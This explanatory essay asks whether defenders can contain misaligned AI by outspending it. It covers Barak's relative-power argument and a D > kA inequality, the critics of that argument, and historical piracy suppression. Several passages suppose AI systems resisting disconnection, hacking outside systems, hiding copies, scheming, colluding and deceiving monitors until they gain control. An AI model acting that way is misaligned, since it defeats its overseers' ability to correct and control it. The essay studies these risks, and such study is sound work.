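# Can states and firms contain misaligned AI by superior power?

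## What does it mean to contain misaligned AI by superior power?

Containment by superior power is a proposed way for humanity to survive AI that turns out to have the wrong aims. Most AI safety research tries to make each powerful system trustworthy before people depend on it. Advocates of containment expect some systems to go wrong anyway and hope that stronger opponents will contain them. If governments, companies and well-behaved AI systems together have far more resources than a misaligned AI, that AI might still do damage, as pirates and terrorists do, but it would have no chance of taking over.

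Containment here means that stronger opponents keep a misaligned AI marginal once it is loose, much as the police in a well-run country keep organized crime marginal without ever getting rid of it. Engineers also use the word in a different sense, for locking a program inside a sealed computer.

The disagreement is over whether every powerful AI must have the right aims, or whether it is enough that those with the wrong aims stay weak relative to everyone else. The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes the second position in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), where he argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold something close to the opposite. In a review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler explains their worry by a comparison with rocketry. A space agency that loses a lander can spend a few hundred million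 dollars and try again, whereas a failure to control superintelligence could kill everyone on Earth. Much of the appeal of containment is that if a misaligned AI can lose, people can learn from the episode and try again.

### Misaligned, rogue, superintelligent

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An AI can do its job badly without being misaligned. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock. The program was trying to make money, as its designers wanted, so it failed through lack of competence. He compares this to an employee who gives a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee who steals from the company. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to sort every case.

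Plenty of misaligned behavior would not threaten anyone's future. Another of Carlsmith's examples is an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. That may be very bad for the town without power, but the harm is limited to that town. Now suppose the same system broke into outside computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it. It would then be a rogue AI, meaning a misaligned AI that acts against the people responsible for it and outside their control. Carlsmith expects capable misaligned systems to tend to go rogue, even if they don't hate people, because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any objective.

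Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Carlsmith warns against assuming that such an AI could do anything. An AI can be better than humans and still be far from arbitrarily capable, and one that outperforms the best individual workers may still not outperform the best human organizations using the best technology of the day.

That technology would include other AI, so the term "defenders" covers the states, firms and AI systems that work to prevent, detect and stop harm from rogue AI. When a cloud company's monitoring software detects a hijacked account and shuts it off, both the company and the software are defenders. If the defenders were only human, a superintelligence would outthink them more or less by definition, and the proposal would hardly be worth discussing.

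Compute, the computing power available to train and run AI, is a rough measure of strength on both sides. An AI with more compute can run more copies of itself, run them faster, or train new systems. The measure leaves out factories, weapons and legal authority, and it ignores that one developer may get far more out of the same chips than another. But it gives some meaning to the comparisons the argument depends on, such as "ten times stronger".

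### Absolute and relative power

An agent's absolute power is what it can do when nobody resists, and its relative power is what it can do against the opposition it actually meets. For example, an AI might be an extremely good hacker by today's standards, but Carlsmith points out that what matters is how its attempts fare against the cybersecurity of its own time, which AI will probably have helped to build.

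The same idea appears in the definition of a "decisive strategic advantage", a term the debate took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, it is a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and what is sufficient depends on the agent's situation. A technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

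But relative power alone doesn't determine whether containment succeeds. Carlsmith argues that whether an AI's bid for power succeeds depends on its absolute capability as well as on the opposition, and the EA Forum entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. An agent that wants to rule has to beat all its opponents and keep them beaten, while one that wants to release a lethal pathogen has to succeed only once. A moderate advantage might be enough for defenders to stop an agent from ruling, but even a huge one might not stop it from causing destruction if the weapon is cheap enough.

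### Asymmetry is not balance

Writers on this subject often confuse a power asymmetry with a balance of power. Here, a power asymmetry means that the defenders have far more resources than the rogue AI. A balance of power, a concept from international relations, exists when rivals of comparable strength stop any one of them from dominating.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, of which a state called North holds 90, a state called South holds 8, and a rogue AI holds 2. Together, the two states have 49 times as much compute as the rogue, so South is safe from the AI. But there is no balance of power, because North could overpower South and the rogue combined, and South therefore has no protection against North.

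If North instead has 34 units and South and the rogue AI have 33 each, any two of them outweigh the third, so none can dominate as long as the other two will combine. This is a classic balance of power, with the rogue AI as one of the great powers. The states outweigh it only two to one even when they cooperate, and individually they barely match it.

Both conditions can also hold at once, say with 49 units for each state and 2 for the rogue. But superior resources protect people only to the extent that defenders use them against the rogue. If North and South instead spend everything on deterring each other, the rogue's 2 units are enough to give the advantage to whichever state makes a deal with it.

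Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "balance of power", which can mean either equilibrium or one side's preponderance. Ernst Haas complained of this confusion in *The Balance of Power* (1953) and cited Raymond Garthoff's count of 250 uses of such expressions in Soviet writing. Seventeen meant equilibrium, ten meant preponderance, and most of the others meant the relation or distribution of forces. According to *Balance of Power* (2015), an entry in a lexicon of Asia-Pacific security, Haas found eight definitions and Martin Wight found nine. Barak's wording is ambiguous in the same way. He writes that "the balance between aligned and unaligned intelligence matters", but he wants a ratio heavily in favor of the aligned side, not an even one.

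World politics since the Cold War provides a real example of one state having far more power than any other. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro described the American military as ten times as powerful as any other and the United States as the only great power, with nothing to balance it. War between great powers was therefore out of the question, but the United States was still at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after 1989. Its superior power also didn't give it full control. Monteiro counted North Korea among the states able to deter any other, including the United States. Some rogue AIs might similarly be far weaker than their opponents but too dangerous to remove.

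### Survival, control and harm

Someone who says that superior power "works" against misaligned AI may mean that humanity survives, that humans stay in control of their collective future, or that the world avoids great harm. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the next.

In the fourth step of Carlsmith's six-step argument for existential risk, misaligned AI systems seek power in ways that together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. In the fifth, this scales up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Someone who believes in containment can accept the fourth step and reject the fifth, expecting humans to still run the world after a trillion-dollar disaster. Carlsmith doesn't think the fifth step follows automatically from the fourth. He finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money, seize infrastructure and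 manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans will contain and correct them each time. He nonetheless put the chance of all six steps happening by 2070 at about 5 percent in 2021, and raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. Barak's thesis is mainly about survival, and he says outright that a misaligned superintelligence could cause massive harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A program that nobody can track down would meet this definition even if it only mined cryptocurrency on stolen servers. Containment by superior power concerns a different kind of control. Its advocates concede that some systems may escape but maintain that humans will stay in charge of human affairs.

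Humans could also lose control of their affairs without any rogue AI to fight. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts scenarios in which people passively cede control as loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as the capacity to counteract disturbances, so AI could disrupt human control without gaining any itself. Giving humans more firepower or compute would not obviously remedy either kind of loss.

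Humans could also survive without keeping control. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* objected that "disempowerment" can describe a world in which humans receive less than 1 percent of all income but live very well and are treated decently. Carlsmith would still call it an existential catastrophe if AI systems forced such a world on people permanently, since it would drastically reduce the value of the futures open to them. The ranking of the three claims depends on accepting Carlsmith's view, because those who think comfort is enough may hold that people could lose control without suffering great harm.

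Carlsmith also considers an in-between outcome, in which humans share power with a misaligned AI that they can't dislodge, perhaps because it has hidden too many copies of itself or holds weapons that would make a fight too destructive. He thinks this situation would already be dire, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to expand. A defender of containment could reply that states already live with hostile regimes and criminal networks on similar terms, but that reply works only if the AI doesn't expand any further.

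### One AI or many

In the early literature, the central danger was a single AI stronger than everyone else combined. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. He suggested that a decisive lead in AI could produce one, since the leader could use its technology to stop others from catching up. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the scenario famous and gave a chapter to the decisive strategic advantage. According to the publisher's summary, humanity's survival would then depend on the superintelligence's goals. In that scenario, superior power could not contain the AI, because no one would be left who could seriously oppose it.

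Readers soon challenged this picture. In October 2014, an online reading group discussed the chapter under Katja Grace's post *Superintelligence 7*. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted there that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that even a ten-thousandfold gain would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He thought AI might bring dominance if its abilities jumped quickly and took the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

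Carlsmith showed that humans would not necessarily be safe just because no single AI was dominant. He observes that chimpanzees are powerless relative to humans even though no one person or institution rules the world. If nearly all of the most capable AI systems sought power in misaligned ways and drove most scientific and economic growth, humans would be in a tenuous position even if those systems were evenly matched. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future shaped by one superintelligence unipolar and a future shaped by several multipolar. They tentatively judge multipolar futures safer, partly because humans may be able to join a coalition when AIs are rivals, though they add that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AIs.

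The comparison between one AI and many is still disputed. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues for many actors because a single AI, even an aligned one, is a single point of failure, but it grants that decentralization alone guarantees nothing. For containment, the number of AI systems matters less than how power is divided between the aligned and the misaligned. One aligned AI policing a few weak rogue AIs would satisfy the proposal without multipolarity, while a thousand evenly matched AIs would not satisfy it if all of them were misaligned.

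## How does the argument for containment by superior power run?

Boaz Barak set out the argument in January 2025, as the last item in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He begins by conceding that humanity could not survive a hostile superintelligence that had no equals. His case is about a different world, in which many states and firms have superintelligent AI and some of that AI is misaligned. He writes informally and admits to oversimplifying, but his reasoning comes down to six premises:

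1. The damage a misaligned AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, not on its absolute power.
2. Compute is a rough measure of intelligence.
3. Those who control compute can spend it on attack, on defense, or on neutral work such as making a profit.
4. The world is fairly orderly today because spending on defense, policing and safety dominates spending by criminals, terrorists and rogue states.
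5. Greater intelligence makes each unit of resources more effective for attackers and defenders alike, and the gain is not infinite.
6. Very large attacks probably cost the attacker disproportionately more than small ones.

He concludes that as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates the attackers', society should be able to keep roughly the order it has now.

The important step is to assume that both sides have superintelligence, much as Carlsmith judges an AI hacker against the defenses that exist at the same time. If AI makes thieves and guards each a hundred times more effective, and the guards were already winning, they should keep winning.

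AI may not help both sides equally, and Barak grants that the safe ratio of defenders to attackers could change. He relies on the weaker claim that the attackers' advantage is finite. That is easy to accept, but it only guarantees that some degree of superiority would be enough, and the defenders may not have it. If one attacker could undo the work of a million equally capable defenders, the advantage would be finite and containment would still be hopeless.

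Barak also doubts that intelligence is what attackers lack. He thinks that in cases like Pearl Harbor, the September 11 attacks and the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, more intelligence, meaning both better spying and better thinking, would often have helped the defender most. Attackers who were better at predicting the outcome might not have attacked, since such attacks more often than not failed to advance their aims. This is less comforting when the attacker is a superintelligence. An AI that predicts outcomes well would skip the attacks that backfire, but it could wait for one that would work and then carry it out.

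### Dangerous inventions

A new technology might undermine this argument by making destruction easy. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilization will be devastated by default unless it governs itself far more tightly than it does now. Barak rejects this hypothesis. He believes that if aligned superintelligences dominate unaligned ones, the aligned ones will discover any dangerous technology first and give everyone time to prepare. His example of such a technology is SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that could make nuclear weapons cheaper to produce.

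But an early discovery helps only if the defenders can finish preparing before the attackers catch up. An AI might find a new way of making a weapon in a week, while a country might need five years to replace the equipment that the weapon threatens. More compute would speed up the research but not necessarily the construction.

Barak's answer is partly political. Bostrom assumed that governments have a limited capacity for preventive measures, and Barak replies that they mobilized quickly and imposed harsh restrictions in the COVID-19 pandemic. He has since become more pessimistic. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that society is not ready for AI and shows no sign of getting ready, and that "it is hard to overestimate government's capability for inaction". Both views can be true, because a government can be slow to prepare and quick to react once people are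 dying. But a quick reaction would come too late against a technology that kills most of its victims in the first attack.

### The S-shaped curve

Barak illustrates how much effort large attacks take by graphing damage against the attacker's effort. The curve is S-shaped, staying close to zero at first because a weak attacker accomplishes almost nothing. It then climbs steeply and flattens near the top, because the last survivors are the hardest to reach. He expects changes in the balance between attack and defense to stretch or compress the curve along the effort axis, but he thinks wiping out all of humanity would remain extremely hard.

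He gives no formula, but a simple one with this shape is

damage = x² / (1 + x²),

where damage runs from 0 to 1 and x is the attacker's effort, counted in multiples of the effort that does half the maximum damage. An attacker with x = 0.1 does about 1 percent of the maximum damage. At x = 1 the damage is 50 percent, at x = 3 it is 90 percent, and at x = 10 it is 99 percent. Reaching 99.9 percent takes x of about 32. If better defenses double the effort that half the damage requires, they double all of these efforts. The exact numbers mean nothing, since another exponent would give different ones, but they show how the argument works. Weak rogue AIs would be nearly harmless, and an AI that wanted to kill everyone would need many times the resources of one that wanted to kill half.

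The steep middle of the curve is much less reassuring. Between x = 1/3 and x = 1, tripling the effort raises the damage from 10 percent to 50 percent, so a modest error in estimating a rogue AI's resources could be the difference between a disaster and a collapse. The flat top is also little help to anyone who cares about more than bare survival, because an AI that wants to rule doesn't need to kill the last survivors and could take control at a level of damage well below the top.

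Barak's evidence that larger harms are disproportionately hard to cause is that killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many smaller ones. That seems right for bombs and guns. But large attacks might also be rare because few terrorists want to kill as many people as possible, in which case their rarity is weaker evidence of difficulty. Some weapons would also change how quickly the difficulty rises with the number of deaths, as well as how difficult killing is overall. For example, once an attacker has released a contagious pathogen, further deaths require no additional effort.

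### Writing the condition down

Barak speaks of "safe ratios" without writing an inequality, but one follows easily. Let D be the compute that defenders use for defense and A the compute that attackers use for attack. Let k be the offense-defense ratio, meaning the number of units of defensive effort needed to offset one unit of attacking effort. Containment then requires

D > kA.

Suppose defenders use 20 percent of the world's compute (D) and rogue AIs use 1 percent (A). If k = 10, the defenders need more than 10 percent, so containment holds. If k = 50, they need more than 50 percent, so containment fails. The defenders' twentyfold advantage, the ratio of D to A, is enough only if k is below 20.

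The ratio also shows what happens when AI amplifies the two sides unequally. Suppose that k was 10 before some advance in AI, and that the advance makes attackers a times as effective and defenders d times as effective. The new ratio is

k = 10 × a/d.

In this argument, what matters is the attackers' power relative to the defenders', rather than the absolute power of either. If both become a thousand times as effective, k stays at 10 and nothing changes, however frightening the new attackers would look by the old standards. But if attackers become thirty times as effective and defenders only six times, k rises to 50, and the defenders in the example are no longer safe.

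In the example, 79 percent of compute is doing neutral work. Defenders facing k = 50 could win by moving a little over 30 percentage points of it into defense, if the owners agreed and the computers were useful for that purpose. But even if defenders used all the compute that the rogues didn't have, making D equal to 1 − A, they would win only if A < 1/(k + 1). At k = 50, rogue AIs with 2 percent of the world's compute would be slightly too strong for everyone else combined.

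Barak wants society to always spend a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute on safety research, monitoring and mitigation. He opposes plans to solve safety with AI first and put AI to productive use afterwards, because he expects no clear break between the two stages. He also thinks that monitoring AI systems may take more compute than running them. In terms of the inequality, he wants a large and steady D. But a fixed fraction works only while A and k stay low enough, so it might later become insufficient.

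Defenders can also try to lower k, and Barak argues that detection does this better than refusal. An attacker can keep rephrasing a dangerous request that a chatbot refuses, and needs to succeed only once. But if the provider watches for suspicious patterns and investigates them, the attacker must avoid notice on every attempt.

The inequality is still a crude summary because k depends on the kind of attack. The k for breaking into computers may be very different from the k for spreading a disease, and an intelligent attacker would look for the kind of attack with the highest k.

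### What Barak does not claim

Barak concludes that there is no absolute level of intelligence above which a single misaligned AI means doom, whatever the rest of the world is like. Someone could accept that and still expect disaster, for example because they expect misaligned AIs to have most of the compute.

When readers of the essay challenged him, he clarified that he had in mind a lead large enough for others to completely dominate rogue AIs, as the United States dominates North Korea, and not a rivalry like the nuclear one between the United States and Russia. He doesn't treat containment as a reason to relax about alignment. The essay opens with the claim that AI safety will not be solved on its own, because the technology is moving faster than the markets and institutions that would have to adapt to it.

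### The cat food company

A bolder version of the argument does not rely on aligned defenders. It comes from an online discussion of *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *The Problem*, like Carlsmith, predicts that an AI with almost any goal will seek resources. A commenter known as Roko replied that MIRI misunderstands how the world works. He argued that outcomes come from many agents interacting, and he expects dozens or hundreds of AI designs, organized into competing firms.

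He asks what would happen if a cat food company stopped making cat food and tried to conquer the world so that it could then make as much as it liked. Its competitors would take its customers with new flavors and better marketing. The police and the government would try to stop the coup, and they would probably win because they specialize in preventing coups and start with more resources. A misaligned AI firm would likewise face every other AI firm, along with AI-backed governments that want to preserve property rights.

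Roko thinks agents with all sorts of aims will support a system that prevents theft and murder, because these crimes destroy more than the perpetrators gain. His argument therefore requires only that the strongest AI systems not want to be robbed, while Barak's requires them to be on humanity's side. Human employees mostly work for money rather than out of devotion to the company's mission, and companies still function. Roko believes that a firm made of misaligned agents can likewise be better behaved than its members.

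The example shows well why most agents that want to rule the world would fail, but it's less convincing about an AI that hides its plans. A cat food company that kept making good cat food while it prepared its coup would lose no customers, and the police would have no reason to visit. Human plotters also have to recruit other people, any of whom might inform on them, while an AI might need only copies of itself. One reply in the discussion added that many of the supposedly competing AIs could be instances of a few scheming models that share the same aims, and so would have little reason to compete.

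Another reply was that property rights would survive but wouldn't save anyone, because firms much smarter than people could legally take everything from them through manipulative advertising, fine print and lobbying. A third was that farm animals live among thriving markets and own nothing. Roko concedes that AIs could settle on a system of property rights that excludes humans, as the human system excludes animals, but he thinks it would be hard to get there gradually from the present system. So the argument gives a decent reason to doubt that one firm will seize the world by force. But whether humans would keep a worthwhile share of the world depends on who writes the rules, which the cat food company example doesn't address.

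### Control without alignment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think society can manage misaligned AI without first solving alignment, but from very different assumptions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject the idea of a world full of superintelligences and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's environment, which they say humans have always increased through tools.

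Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger as a chain in which AI systems become more capable, then acquire more power, and then escape human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. They say that people who fear superintelligence see no hope of doing this with very capable systems, and therefore concentrate on giving powerful systems the right aims.

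Many of their methods come from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Monitoring alerts people when a system behaves unexpectedly, and a circuit breaker stops it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. For instance, a company could let an AI pay suppliers from one account with a daily limit. The company would freeze the account after any unusual payment and keep each transfer reversible for a day. Even if the AI had terrible aims, the company would lose at most one day's limit.

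Narayanan and Kapoor want defenses against outside threats at the points where attacks arrive. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, so training a model to refuse is a poor safeguard. Spam filters, browser warnings and secure operating systems work no matter who wrote the message. They expect the same defenses to help against misaligned AI. These defenses are part of a broader policy they call resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm. They oppose nonproliferation, which would limit how many people have powerful AI. They argue that if a few approved models served everyone, a flaw in one of them could cause failures everywhere.

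Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, partly because organizations don't hand important decisions to untested systems. A robot that broke traffic laws because its owner asked for paperclips "as quickly as possible" would be sent back for repairs long before anyone let it run a factory. The obvious objection is that a deceptive AI would obey traffic laws until it ran the factory. They reply that deception is an engineering problem and that AI also helps detect it. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote more emphatically that control without alignment doesn't "even seem particularly hard".

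Their case leaves out military AI, although armies are among the defenders that would have to fight a rogue AI and among the most likely places for one to get weapons. They also admit that some of the measures they favor, such as releasing open models and spreading regulation among many agencies, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Wide access to AI increases D, because every hospital and small business can use it for defense, but it also increases A.

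Kapoor and Narayanan conceded more in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They point out that software for finding security flaws has outperformed unaided humans for years and has been free to everyone, yet defenders benefited more than attackers because they knew their own systems better and used the tools to repair them. But teenagers could take down major websites for a time in the early internet, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may upset the balance again. Schools, hospitals and power grids would then be at real risk, and they describe governments' record on resilience as underwhelming. Attackers also don't have to wait for a large organization to change its habits, which removes one of the delays that make Kapoor and Narayanan relaxed about AI's effect on jobs.

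### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The best-known reply came in 2025 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group agrees that control is valuable while AI is near human level. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI progress accelerates rapidly once AI systems can do AI research, and a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But the group expects control methods to fail against superintelligence.

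The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides the enemies of anyone's computer into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password is probably enough against ordinary criminals, but nothing will help against Mossad, because it will find another way in. Ordinary computer security assumes that people know which of their tools they can trust, that their enemies won't spend a nation's resources on them, and that no hacker can overthrow the legal order that protects them. These assumptions hold against criminals, but the AI Futures Project expects a hostile superintelligence to break all of them. The project recommends not making such an enemy in the first place, which for AI means alignment.

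Barak has an answer to this that Narayanan and Kapoor don't. Mickens's victim is a private person facing an intelligence service alone, so the attacker has far more power. States face foreign intelligence services all the time and survive because they have their own. If the defenders have the equivalent of a hundred Mossads and the rogue AI is equivalent to one, Mickens's joke applies much less. But the group's comparison with espionage is still a problem for Barak, because an intelligence service constantly has to worry that its own officers are working for the enemy, and a state with a hundred services of uncertain loyalty is not obviously safer than a state with none.

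Narayanan and Kapoor, who attribute the reply to the group's Scott Alexander, answered that it mostly doesn't address their argument. They think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in institutions and the physical world, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. By November 2025 the two sides had agreed on more than either expected. In their joint Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no system should have enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned.

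They still disagreed about "strong AGI", which they defined as AI able to do virtually everything that top humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. *AI 2027* predicts that every method of control except alignment will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect such systems soon, but they agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, their view of AI as normal technology would have failed or stopped being useful. Their version of the argument is therefore a poor guide to containing superintelligence, because they argued that society can handle AI up to a certain level and predicted that AI won't soon pass it.

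### Which premises are empirical, and where alignment returns

Some of Barak's premises need little evidence. One is that compute can go to attack, defense or neutral work. This is a way of sorting uses, and it's hard to see how it could be false. Another is that harm depends on relative power, which is close to common sense, at least for attacks that someone can resist.

The rest of the argument is empirical. Historians can investigate whether superior resources are what keeps pirates and terrorists marginal. Researchers can in principle measure how closely compute tracks intelligence, though the answer could change if somebody discovers a much more efficient way to train AI. The values of k and the shape of the damage curve depend on weapons and defenses, many of which don't exist yet. The argument also depends on the defenders having most of the compute and using enough of it for defense,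 which is a prediction about politics and business as much as technology.

D still depends on alignment. Barak's condition is that *aligned* superintelligences dominate unaligned ones, so a data center full of misaligned AI doesn't count toward D merely because a friendly government owns it. If that AI acts against its owners, it counts toward A. In the earlier example, D was 20 percent, A was 1 percent and k was 10, so the defenders had twice what they needed. If the AI running on a twentieth of the defenders' compute turns against them, D falls to 19 percent and A rises to 2 percent. The defenders now need more than 20 percent, so containment fails.

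Containment therefore still requires alignment, but less of it. Developers don't have to align every system, which helps because nobody can control what every developer in the world builds, but they do have to align nearly all of the defenders' systems. Barak wants AI to follow written rules rather than to love humanity. It should follow them precisely where they are clear and in a way that ordinary people would find reasonable where they aren't, even when someone is trying to trick it. But he says that nobody yet knows how to achieve this with the reliability that high stakes require. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach also needs some alignment, because their methods of control include AI judges that assess proposed actions and simpler AI systems that oversee more capable ones.

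In March 2026, Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. He thought that perhaps the best news in AI safety was that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, which meant that developers could use some models to monitor others. He added that this could change. Models already have enough situational awareness that, if they did start scheming, it would be hard even to measure their alignment. Defenders would then no longer know how much of their own compute to count in D.

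## What does the suppression of piracy show?

Piracy is a useful test of Barak's premise in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that order lasts because defenders outspend attackers, since it has a long record and pirates were nearly always much weaker than the states whose ships they robbed. Navies still often took years to get rid of pirates, who sometimes came back, which suggests that superior power is not enough by itself.

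### The Atlantic, 1716 to 1726

Many of the Atlantic pirates of this decade started out hunting for treasure in the wrecks of a Spanish fleet. There were 1,800 to 2,400 pirates between 1716 and 1718 and fewer than 200 by 1726, according to an account on the website Weapons and Warfare. The Royal Navy employed about 13,000 men in an average year, so it outnumbered the pirates by more than five to one even at their peak.

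Most of the British navy never went near pirates, because Britain kept its main fleet at home to guard against invasion. The historian David Wilson (2017), in *Pirates, Merchants, and Imperial Authority in the British Atlantic, 1716-1726*, counts an average of 24 navy ships in pirate waters outside Europe in 1722. Their only measurable success that year was the defeat of Bartholomew Roberts off the coast of Africa, after which the British hanged 52 of his crew. In the Caribbean and North America, navy ships caught no pirates between 1719 and 1721. Two trading vessels from Jamaica did capture the pirate captains Jack Rackham and Charles Vane. An anonymous critic complained in 1724 that pirates had risen up "like Mushrooms, under the very noses" of the navy.

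In the inequality D > kA, Britain's D was much smaller than the size of its navy suggests, and some of it was of doubtful value. When the East India Company asked for protection, the navy sent four ships to the Indian Ocean, the strongest force it sent against pirates anywhere. Their commander, Thomas Mathews, caught no pirates and spent much of his two years there trading for his own profit. Crew members testified that he had sold beer, wine and liquor to a retired pirate on Madagascar. A court martial later fined him four months' pay for his trading.

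Wilson attributes the decline of piracy to separate measures by merchants, colonies and the navy that gradually made it more dangerous and less profitable, not to a coordinated war on pirates. Convoys and patrols pushed pirates away from the richest ships and toward small coastal traders. The Crown offered rewards, which according to CrimeReads' *Turning the Tide Against Piracy in America* ranged from £20 for an ordinary crew member to £100 for a captain, with £200 for any pirate who helped bring his own captain to justice.

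Pirates also lost places where they could sell stolen goods and buy the supplies they needed. Colonial ports that had once welcomed them no longer did. On Madagascar, slave traders had supplied them. The East India Company sued the owners of ships that called there, and settled for between £600 and £1,200. Wilson finds no reports of British ships going to Madagascar to supply pirates after 1721. He is cautious about how much this mattered, because pirates could sometimes buy supplies elsewhere, for instance from Dutch merchants at Cochin in India.

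Many pirates gave up piracy voluntarily. French and Spanish officials offered pardons that let them keep all or most of their plunder. One crew reached the Caribbean with £1,200 a man and some diamonds, and the Spanish at Portobello gave them a full pardon in return for 20 percent of it. Wilson thinks pirates dispersing in this way, rather than naval victories, explains much of the rapid fall in their numbers after 1722. The navy still contributed, since a man who is already rich has more reason to retire if warships are looking for him. But it helped mostly by persuading pirates to quit, which works only against an opponent who is willing to stop.

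### Raiders with a state behind them

British merchants were still losing ships after 1726. By then they were complaining mainly about the guardacostas, Spanish coast guard vessels that seized British ships on the pretext that they were smuggling. Many of the guardacostas had been privateers, privately owned ships licensed by a government to attack the enemy in wartime. In a 1726 petition, merchants put their losses at more than £300,000 since the peace of 1713.

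Unlike a pirate, a guardacosta could repair in a Spanish port, sell its captures in a lawful market and count on the governor to ignore complaints. The Royal Navy was far stronger than any of these ships, but in peacetime it could do little against a vessel with a Spanish commission unless it could prove piracy. The raids continued into the 1730s and helped cause a war between Britain and Spain in 1739.

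England had earlier done much the same to Spain. In the later seventeenth century, Jamaica relied on plunder to pay for its trade and plantations. The encyclopedia article *Golden Age of Piracy* quotes a colonial official who thought it "very harsh to hang people that brings in gold to these provinces".

The Barbary corsairs, who sailed from Algiers, Tunis and Tripoli in North Africa, lasted much longer than the Atlantic pirates. For about three centuries they seized ships and held the people aboard for ransom or as slaves, with the backing of the local rulers. European powers had much bigger navies but commonly paid tribute for safe passage, because paying was cheaper than fighting. The United States also agreed to pay Algiers in 1795, six years before it went to war with Tripoli, so *Golden Age of Piracy* oversimplifies when it contrasts European payment with American refusal. A British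 and Dutch fleet bombarded Algiers in 1816 and forced its ruler to free his Christian captives, but raiding did not end for good until France conquered the city in 1830.

A state could also let others pay for suppressing piracy. VoxEU quotes a newspaper correspondent who asked in 1867 why English taxpayers should pay the whole cost of suppressing piracy off China when French, American and German merchants also traded there. He thought a couple of gunboats from each country would be enough. States would be similarly tempted to let others pay for containing rogue AI.

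In each of these cases the stronger side had the ships it needed, or could have built them. Governments tolerated raiders because the raiders hurt a rival or because somebody else was paying. This is a problem for Barak's argument, which treats states as defenders. A government might shelter a rogue AI that attacked only its enemies, much as Spanish governors sheltered the guardacostas, and the AI would then have some of that state's resources as well as its own.

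### Somalia

Somali pirates had no such sponsor, but they operated from a country without an effective government to stop them. They hijacked ships and held the crews and cargo for ransom. The World Bank's *The Pirates of Somalia* (2013) counted 149 ships ransomed since 2005, for a total of $315 million to $385 million. Between 82 and 97 seafarers died in attacks, in captivity or during rescues. The United Nations began to authorize action in 2008, and more than 40 countries eventually took part in military operations. Even so, reported incidents kept rising to a peak of 243 in 2011, before falling to 63 in the first nine months of 2012.

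Navies were only part of the reason for the fall in Somali piracy. *The Economic Cost of Somali Piracy, 2012* (Bellish 2013), a study for the One Earth Future Foundation, lists the shipping industry's own precautions and the spread of private armed guards as the other main causes. About 30 percent of ships carried guards in 2011 and at least 50 percent in 2012. Threatening young Somalis with prison seems to have achieved much less. The World Bank noted that pirate leaders could make up for the risk by paying recruits more, which cost them little in such a poor country.

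The defenders won, but piracy cost the world about 40 times what the pirates collected in 2011 and more than 180 times in 2012. In 2011, according to The World (2017), shipowners paid $160 million in ransoms for 31 ships, out of a total cost of up to $6.9 billion. In 2012, Bellish found, ransoms fell to about $32 million, but the total cost fell only to around $6 billion. That total included up to $2 billion for guards and security equipment, $1.5 billion for the extra fuel ships burned by sailing faster, and $1.1 billion for military operations.

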